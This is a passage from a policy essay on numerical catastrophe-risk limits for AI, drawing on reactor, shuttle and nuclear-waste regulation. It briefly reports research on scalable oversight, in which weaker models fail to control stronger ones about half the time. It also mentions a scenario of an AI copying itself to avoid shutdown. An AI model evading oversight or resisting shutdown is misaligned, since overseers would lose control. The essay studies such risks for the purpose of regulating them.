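Downer and Ramana, who study technology and nuclear policy, point out that people trust engineers because experience keeps confirming what engineers say. Bridges stay up and phones connect. People extend that trust to reactor safety figures, which lack the same confirmation. There are so few reactors, with such varied designs, that checking the figures would take thousands of years.

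The calculations affect safety rules. Downer and Ramana write that reactor manufacturers now commonly claim more than a million reactor-years between catastrophic failures, and that the US regulator treats an accident on the scale of Fukushima as hypothetical. US rules therefore require evacuation zones and stocks of medication for minor leaks but not for the worst accidents.

One early prediction has had time to meet a record. In 1975 a study for the US regulator, known as the Rasmussen report, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one. How many there have been depends on what one counts:

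| What counts as an accident | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Reactors, adding two French ones in which some fuel melted | 7 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.01% |

The last column assumes independent accidents, which is wrong for Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled all three reactors. The 0.4% and 0.01% therefore make the prediction look worse than it was. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design, and the Rasmussen report covered American ones. The United States has had one core melt in a little under 5,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22%.

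Downer and Ramana write that accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. That is true of the million-year figures, since the worldwide accident rate has been 150 to 250 times higher, but those figures mostly describe new designs with short records of their own. The 1975 estimate looks too low by a factor of three to five, which would have been a tolerable error for many purposes. In 1978 a review group told the regulator that the 1975 study had greatly understated its margins of error, much as the teams in the European exercises understated theirs.

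Accidents seldom damage the method's reputation. Downer and Ramana observe that governments treated Chernobyl and Fukushima as one-offs with little bearing on other reactors. In an earlier paper on Fukushima, Downer described four ways people defend risk assessments after a disaster. They say that the estimate allowed for rare events and one happened, that the failed reactor was unlike the others, that the operators broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the fault.

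Each defence can be true, and each can be examined:

- The appeal to bad luck is a matter of arithmetic. It was plausible for one core melt at 1 in 20,000, and hopeless for two shuttle losses at 1 in 100,000.
- The appeal to a different design works better for Chernobyl than for Fukushima. Downer and Ramana note that Vermont Yankee, an American plant, had a reactor of similar design to the ones lost in Japan, and that the US regulator had recently renewed its licence for 20 years.
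- Blaming the operators concedes that the estimate was wrong, because it was supposed to describe a reactor run by real people.
- A repair does make the next reactor safer, as the shuttle's later flights suggest. It does nothing for the record of the people who missed the fault and will make the next estimate.

Weinberg defended the method on different grounds. An error of a factor of ten can be acceptable when comparing risks, such as those of reactors and dams. Calculating the risk also forces engineers to look for weak points, and fixing the defects they find makes a reactor safer, even if no one can say by how much. This is a strong reason to make AI companies build risk models, but a weaker reason to believe the total risk they calculate, which a regulator relies on if it drops the worst accidents from its emergency plans.

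### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number for a risk to all humanity comes from the atomic bomb project. In 1942 physicists worried that the bomb's heat might set off a chain reaction among the nitrogen nuclei in the air and burn the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and wrote in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Calculation showed that the chance was slightly less, and the work went on.

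In Buck's account, three in a million was a limit, and the physicists' estimate of the risk was just below it. Later writers often quote the limit as the estimate. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

No known document contains the calculation. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem during the war, denied there was ever any such probability and said ignition was simply impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the technical report on the question at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first test. It contains no numerical probability either.

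"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) compares the energy that burning air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose as radiation. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature considered. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could reach. The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and has little experimental support.

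Turning a ratio of 1.6 into a probability requires a judgement about how wrong the ratio could be. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the typical error is 10%, the chance that gains really exceed losses is about 1 in 770,000, which is close to Compton's figure. With a typical error of 15%, the chance is about 1 in 1,200. The report doesn't establish which typical error is right, so a physicist could have reported either probability and truthfully said that it came from a calculation.

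In 2025 Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT drew on this story to name the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an advanced AI system because their oversight of it fails. Tegmark wants companies to calculate it before they build such a system. The team tried to calculate it using games in which weaker AI models tried to oversee stronger ones. When the stronger model was good enough to win ten out of eleven games in an ordinary contest, the overseers succeeded at most about 52% of the time.

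Those success rates are measurements that other researchers can repeat. Applying them to a real system requires judging that the games resemble real oversight and that a failure of oversight would lead to a loss of control. Compton's own number, which gives the proposal its name, also mixed a calculation with a judgement that nobody wrote down.

### Why a judgement can still be worth stating

The shuttle shows that judgements can differ in quality before anyone knows the outcome. In 1986 nobody could have proved that 1 in 100 was right, but a reader could have asked each side for its reasons. One side had a count of 2,900 rocket flights, and the other had confidence in its procedures. AI has no comparable record for the whole chain from a model to a catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, but there is much more evidence about the early steps, such as how often safeguards fail.

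Because the managers stated a number, Feynman could also challenge it. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He could not have done this calculation if they had said only that a loss was "very unlikely". Hubinger's figure can be examined in the same way. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risks low. If next year's risk were exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the other nine years of the decade would have to average about 1.2% each to reach 10%, more than a hundredfold rise. Readers can then ask Hubinger when he expects the rise to begin and what would show that it had begun.

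Critics can use the same method against low estimates, provided that companies state them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, reviewed the safety frameworks of five developers. They found that none of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept, and none included a plan to estimate it. A developer that goes ahead is still acting as though the risk is low enough. They ask developers who believe this to put a number on the belief and show their work, even if the number is a guess.

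Their best example concerns AI that is extremely good at persuading people. The version of Anthropic's policy they reviewed left persuasion out because the company did not yet understand it well enough. The same policy required a compelling case that no unexamined danger posed substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that "the risk from persuasion is below X%" would justify leaving it out, whereas not understanding it would not. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.)

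The reviewers have a stake in the answer, since they think superintelligence built with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster, and they expect the companies' figures to look bad. Their request is reasonable whether or not they are right. A company that believes its risk is 1 in 50,000 should be willing to say so, and a company with no belief about its risk should not claim to be within a limit.

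Narayanan and Kapoor worry that publishing numbers does harm, because experts turn vague fears into precise figures and policymakers then turn the figures back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered a 15% chance of doom optimistic. Words may well be better for a speech about priorities. But a numeric limit has to be compared with an estimate, and replacing the estimate with "low" would keep the same judgement while hiding its size.

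Valentine suggests that an honest way to give an estimate is to say that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about the background assumptions, and that you would say 20% if forced to give a number. He admits that people rarely keep these qualifications when they quote the number out of context. A compliance claim could keep them, because a regulator can require them to appear beside the figure.

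Each side accuses the other's experts of having a motive to skew their estimates. Wright sees truth in the charge that alarming figures help AI companies by making their products look powerful, while Collman and colleagues think competition pushes the companies to play the risk down. Both can be true, because the estimates are used differently. An employee's high personal estimate can attract attention without stopping anything, but a compliance claim determines whether a product may be released, so the company gains from a low estimate, as NASA's managers did.

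### Running the two checks on AI

Nobody seems to have run an exercise like the ammonia-plant one on a frontier AI system, though it would cost little compared with training a model. Several teams, some worried about AI and some not, would get the same access to one company's models and safeguards, and each would estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe without seeing the others' figures. The organisers would then go through the risk model step by step to find where the teams' estimates diverged.

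The teams' answers would probably differ widely. Two ways of estimating one hacking success rate differed sevenfold, and the upper range of AI experts' extinction forecasts was at least 100 times the lower range of superforecasters'. If answers typically ranged from a tenth of the middle estimate to ten times it, a company whose middle estimate was 1 in 50,000 would get answers from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000. For its highest estimate to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, the middle one would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. The teams would most likely disagree most about the last link in the chain, for which there is almost no evidence.

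Close agreement between teams would be less reassuring if they had all read the same reports and used the same AI models. The organisers could test for this by secretly altering a few inputs, as Murray and colleagues did with a reviewer, to see whether anyone noticed.

The second check needs old estimates, and companies have published almost none. A rating of "low" from 2026 will be impossible to score in 2030. The few numerical forecasts that can already be scored are about AI's abilities, and the forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. A company could start a scorable record now by publishing, alongside its estimate of catastrophe risk, how often it expects its safeguards to fail and how many serious incidents it expects in the coming year.

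Until such records exist, the only guide to the likely size of the error is the experience of other industries. That evidence is skewed, because people study the shuttle and Fukushima, where the estimates failed, and rarely write about the bridges and airliners that performed as predicted. The 1975 reactor estimate was too low by a factor of three to five. If the early shuttle flights carried the 1 in 10 risk that NASA later calculated, its engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of ten and its managers' by a factor of 10,000. A company that estimates its yearly risk at 1 in 50,000 would be at the limit if its figure were too low by a factor of five, the top of the range for the reactor estimate. Its risk would be twice the limit if its error were as large as the shuttle engineers', and 1 in 5 if it were as large as the managers'.

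## Writing the limit as a rule that can be broken

A company whose risk estimate could be too low by a factor of ten cannot prove itself safe by comparing that estimate with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Some people instead defend the limit as a commitment. The company or its regulator decides how much risk is too much before anyone has an estimate, so nobody can look at a bad result and decide that it was acceptable all along. The commitment is binding only if the limit is written so that outsiders can tell when a company has broken it.

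### Deciding before the result is in

Suppose that a week before a release, a company's analysts put the yearly risk from its AI at 1 in 4,000. Without a limit, its managers can argue that 1 in 4,000 is small, that the product will help cure diseases and that rivals are taking similar risks. If the company published a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 the year before, they have to admit that the estimate is 2.5 times the limit. The physicists who reviewed the RHIC collider had no such limit, and one team calculated a bound of about 1 in 10,000 and then called it comfortable.

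Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting a limit in advance can prevent this. The limit also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so managers can't commission a study and then ignore it. A limit on expected deaths measures hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, which helps a company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Because companies choose their own safeguards, the law doesn't commit them to today's methods. But Koessler and colleagues concede that once the limit is fixed, companies have more reason to produce a low estimate.

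Because estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A company could then decide that the model's benefits justify a breach, or that the estimate was wrong. This greatly weakens the commitment, since its managers would have made the same arguments without a limit. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were split on a strict rule against releasing any system above the limit, with an average answer of 0 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They were much more in favour of closer scrutiny of such a system before release, with an average of 1.49.

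A rule can address both concerns by requiring a company that exceeds the limit to respond in some way, though not always to stop. For example, the company might have to tell the regulator within a week and pay for outside tests. An inspector can check whether it did so, however uncertain the estimate was.

### Wording the event and the period

The limit covers catastrophes in which AI "causes" the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, so the rule has to define "causes". Koessler and colleagues start from a legal test under which AI causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test alone covers too much, because if terrorists used a chatbot to translate one essential paper, their whole attack would count. A narrower rule would count only harm that comes directly from developing, releasing or using a system. Such harm is easier to estimate, but the rule could leave out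 a war that started because AI had wrecked an economy.

Some dangers, such as engineered pandemics, would exist without AI. For these, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the risk that AI adds. The drafters must then choose a baseline. If a company may compare its model with a world that already has its rivals' models, it can truthfully say that it adds almost no risk, and every other company could say the same while the total risk kept rising. Measuring from a world without advanced AI avoids this problem, but nobody can observe such a world.

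The wording also sets a sharp cutoff, so an accident that kills 9% of humanity would not count. A sliding scale avoids this, but the probabilities it allows depend heavily on its starting point. The Dutch nuclear industry limits the probability of accidents that kill ten people to 1 in 100,000 a year, and each tenfold rise in deaths must be 100 times less likely. Extended to 800 million deaths, this scale would allow a probability of about 1.6 in 10^21 a year, which no evidence could support. If the scale instead starts at 1 in 10,000 a year for 800 million deaths, it allows a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 80 million. A drafter could avoid a sliding scale by setting separate limits for two or three sizes of harm and justifying each one.

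A one-year period is easier to forecast but, as AIRO's figures show, it can exclude a danger that grows soon afterwards. Thieves could also copy a model and use it years later. It would be safer to apply the limit to decisions, so that a company estimates the harm a release could do over the next ten years, including through stolen copies. However, ten-year forecasts are much less reliable.

A limit per release would also be too loose by itself. A company that released six models a year, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe, would carry a total annual risk of about 1 in 8,300.

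### Dividing the limit among developers

The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to all AI combined, but a regulator can only penalise particular companies. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that discussions of risk management often concern a single company, although society bears the risk from all of them together. The simplest division among five developers is an equal one, which gives each a limit of 1 in 50,000 a year.

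Equal shares are easy to understand and leave little to lobby over. But a sixth developer with the same share would push the total to 1.2 in 10,000. A regulator could prevent this by dividing the limit into six shares of 1 in 60,000 and keeping one for newcomers. Developers would also get equal shares even though the one with the most capable model probably creates most of the danger. Shares based on capability would be fairer, but companies would fight over them every year. If two companies' systems could cause a catastrophe together, the regulator should count that risk against both, or neither will look for it.

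Developers outside the rule are a harder problem. One foreign company with a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year would raise the worldwide risk to five times the limit, even if every regulated company kept to its share. The total therefore works better as a limit on governments. When the worldwide estimate exceeded it, they would have to seek an agreement abroad or reduce the shares allowed to companies at home.

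### Choosing the figure and who must defend it

A company's estimate usually comes with a range, so the rule has to specify which number to compare with the limit. Suppose an analyst's middle estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above 1 in 5,000. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 1 in 19,000. The company meets the limit if the rule uses the average, but not if it uses the 95% upper bound.

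An upper bound gives the company a reason to reduce its uncertainty, and it protects the public if the middle estimate is too optimistic. But it can miss a serious danger. If an analyst is 96% sure that the risk is 1 in a million and 4% sure that it is 1 in 100, the 95% upper bound is only 1 in a million, while the average is about 4 in 10,000, four times the limit. The average is the better test because it includes every possibility, however unlikely. If regulators want extra caution, they can require the average to be well below the limit.

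Companies know the most about their models, but they benefit from low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators make their own estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors who each judge only one stage of an attack. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate the chance that attackers obtain the pathogen and another the chance that they release it, so that no one person controls the total estimate. Governments also have to contribute, because they hold the intelligence about who might attack. The experts in the survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold. The rule must specify beforehand how to combine estimates from several assessors, because the median can fall within the limit when the average exceeds it.

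The burden of proof may decide more cases than the limit itself. Suppose credible estimates of one company's risk run from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000, and the limit falls between them. The company will pass if the regulator must prove that the risk is above the limit, and fail if the company must prove that it is below. There are good reasons to put the burden on the company, since it profits from the release and has the information about its risk. But the public would then lose the benefits of safe models whose makers couldn't prove their safety. One compromise is to put the burden on the company only once its model has crossed a capability threshold.

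Sometimes nobody can defend any estimate, which is why Anterola and colleagues left the number for biological weapons blank. If a missing estimate counted as compliance, companies would gain by not investigating, and if it always counted as a breach, the rule might ban the whole industry. The rule could instead treat any step that nobody can estimate as certain to happen, so that a company complies only if the other steps alone keep the risk within the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and those other steps have a combined chance of 1 in 2,000, the company would have to show that the remaining step has a chance below 1 in 5.

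Caputo and colleagues would define risk tiers by scenarios when the error in a numerical estimate would be unacceptably large. The top tier would be the full disaster, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it, such as an AI that copies itself but fails to avoid shutdown. If scenarios don't work either, they would use capability thresholds. These alternatives must be at least as strict as the numeric limit, or companies will prefer to have no estimate.

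### What a breach should trigger

British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this standard vague, but experts in the AI survey supported the same arrangement and opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk.

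With one threshold, a company has a strong reason to lower its risk estimate from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 12,000, because the change frees it from every obligation. A second, lower threshold would weaken the incentive to manipulate the figure, because the company would still have to reduce its risk at 1 in 12,000.

### A limit for the next 10,000 years

In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued limits on how much radioactive material may escape from underground nuclear waste sites over 10,000 years. In the Federal Register notice, the EPA called these containment requirements the primary standards for disposal. Under the EPA's *Containment requirements* (2006), the chance of releases exceeding a listed quantity must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of their exceeding ten times that quantity must be below 1 in 1,000.

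Because nobody can wait 10,000 years to check whether a nuclear waste repository meets its limit, EPA wrote that proof "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" and required a "reasonable expectation" of compliance instead. The agency in charge makes that judgement from calculations and the record before it. An AI rule could likewise require a reasonable expectation, based on a published record, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. Critics could then challenge the record without having to prove that a catastrophe was coming.

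But the number matters less under such a standard, because officials decide what is reasonable. EPA also had an easier subject, since rock and groundwater change slowly and follow well-known physics, whereas AI changes several times a year. The probabilities EPA had to assess were large enough to calculate with some confidence. An analyst who simulates 10,000 possible futures for a site exactly at the 1 in 1,000 limit would expect about ten to exceed the release threshold, which is enough for a rough estimate of the probability.

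An appendix to EPA's rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also lets analysts leave out categories of events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year. A similar cut-off would stop arguments about increasingly unlikely AI scenarios, but companies could exploit it by splitting one danger into many small ones. If they could ignore any scenario with less than a 1 in a million chance a year, 200 ignored scenarios could add up to nearly twice the limit. EPA's rule makes this harder because its cut-off applies to whole categories of events.

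### Why the reactor goals stayed out of the rulebook

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals for reactors in 1986. For people living near a plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in other accidents. This limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. If 1,000 people live near a plant that is exactly at the limit, reactor accidents would cause one prompt death among them every 2,000 years on average, so counting deaths could not show whether the plant meets the goal.

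The NRC therefore uses substitutes that engineers can estimate more directly. Serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000. The United States has about 100 reactors, so at that rate of core damage it would have about one such accident a century. These accidents would be rare, but regulators could observe one before many people die, much as they could observe a precursor to an AI catastrophe.

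The NRC's goals limit the regulator more than the plants. Under NRC policy, staff use the goals, with "appropriate consideration of uncertainties", to decide whether all plants need a new requirement. A plant does not break the law just because its calculated risk exceeds a goal.

The substitutes were designed for water-cooled reactors and do not suit every newer design. Some use fuel that is already molten, for example, so core melting is not a useful measure for them. When the NRC's staff drafted Part 53, a licensing route for reactors of any type, they proposed putting the health goals themselves into the rule.

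Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* objected that the health effects were too small to measure in real time, so no plant could show that it complied. The institute supports nuclear power and wants easier licensing, but its point about measurement is correct and applies even more strongly to AI. That point does not rule out a limit on calculated risk. *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* objected instead that the Commission had always meant the goals for reactors in general, not individual plants, and that a fixed number would conflict with the NRC's duty to consider costs for most rules.

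In March 2024 the Commission refused to put the health goals in the rule. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2024), the Commission told staff to require each applicant to propose its own measure of the plant's total risk and explain the method and main assumptions behind it. Meeting that measure would not by itself show that a plant was safe enough, and operators would not have to show continuously that they met it. In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance called the requirement a departure from earlier practice but thought it could allow a complete framework for advanced reactors.

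The final rule took effect on April 29, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants must use risk measures that the NRC finds acceptable. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute criticizes the rule for never defining "safe enough" and expects most applicants to fall back on the old benchmarks. In August the agency released for public comment a draft guide to acceptable measures, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

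Letting applicants propose their own measure is less dangerous for reactors than it would be for AI, because the NRC can judge a proposal against decades of benchmarks. Part 53 also includes requirements that inspectors can check without a probability estimate. Morgan Lewis notes that an applicant may not rely on a single safety feature or human action to deal with events outside the standard set of design accidents. An AI rule could likewise require more than one safeguard, even if a company's risk estimate was well below the limit.

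### The weaker claim at Sizewell B

British regulators settled for a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses for the protection software at Sizewell B, instead of the one in 10,000 first sought. By the rule of three, supporting the original claim would take about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, and the weaker one about 3,000.

The regulators themselves made the requirement ten times easier once the evidence fell short, and they relied more on a simpler backup system. The change could otherwise look like the kind of excuse that a commitment is supposed to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the backup fails once in 1,000 times and that the two systems fail independently. Both would fail together once in 10 million times under the original claim and once in a million under the weaker one. The backup would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 times to restore the original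 figure.

An AI regulator could apply the same principle by letting a company weaken its claim about one safeguard only if it names another that compensates. For example, a company that can no longer show that its model refuses to help with biological weapons might have to allow only vetted customers to use it, and show that this restriction works when the refusals fail.

### When a company rewrites its own commitment

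EPA, the NRC and the British regulators could refuse an applicant, whereas a company that adopts a voluntary limit can change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic's argument concerns competition. It describes safety as "a collective action problem", in which overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one" (quoted in Anterola and colleagues). The argument has some merit. Suppose Anthropic's yearly risk were 1 in 50,000 and each of four rivals' were 1 in 5,000. If Anthropic stopped, the total would fall by only about 2%, and it could rise if Anthropic's customers moved to the rivals.

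But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may be reckless partly because it expects its competitors to be. Anterola and colleagues add that when one company adopts weaker conditions, its rivals face pressure to do the same.

The same revision, version 3.0, removed cyberattacks from the policy's categories of danger. According to Anterola and colleagues, the previous version had named them as a possible serious risk and left the threshold for later, but Anthropic never set one. The company still tests its models' hacking abilities, but no result commits it to adding safeguards.

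The change shows that a voluntary commitment restrains a company only while the company wants it to. The published text still had some value, because critics could point to what Anthropic had promised and when it withdrew the promise. A promise only to act responsibly would have given them nothing definite to point to.

Putting a number in the policy would not have prevented this. A company with an estimate of 1 in 3,000 could raise its limit to 1 in 1,000, or change its method until the estimate fell below 1 in 10,000. In the earlier precursor example, a company that had suffered two thefts of computing power in five years would have a yearly risk of 1 in 250, using the agreed 1 in 100 chance of escalation. It could meet the limit by lowering that figure to 1 in 4,000.

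### Drafting against a rewrite

The most direct protection is to require outside approval before a company changes how it measures risk. The NRC told its staff to look for ways to stop companies from changing an approved risk measure or method without its permission. An AI rule could bar such unapproved changes and require a company that wants a new method to publish the results of both the old and new ones. In the precursor example, the public would see both 1 in 250 and 1 in 10,000, and the 1 in 250 figure would count until the regulator approved the new method.

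A waiting period can also help. If a company could tighten its limit immediately but had to wait a year before loosening it, it could not change the rule to suit a model it was about to release. The delay would sometimes be a problem, for example if new evidence showed that a limit was needlessly strict, so the regulator could have the power to waive the delay and publish its reasons.

A company that won't stop alone should say so at the start. It might promise to pause if its risk estimate exceeds 1 in 50,000 and at least three of its four main rivals have accepted the same terms. This promise is weaker than Anthropic's original one but easier to keep, and rivals would know exactly what would make it binding. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all companies and a shared way of measuring it, which would reduce the pressure to match the least careful developer. Enforcing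 the standard would still require a body with the power to audit and penalise companies.

Regulators can rewrite limits too. In May 2025 a presidential order told the NRC to reconsider its principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the final version of Part 53 no longer uses the term. Putting a limit in law therefore protects it better against a company changing its mind than against a government doing so. Public procedure offers some protection by making changes slow and visible. The commissioners put their reasons for leaving the health goals out of Part 53 on record before the comment period opened in October 2024, so anyone who disagreed had four months to object and more than a year before the rule took effect.
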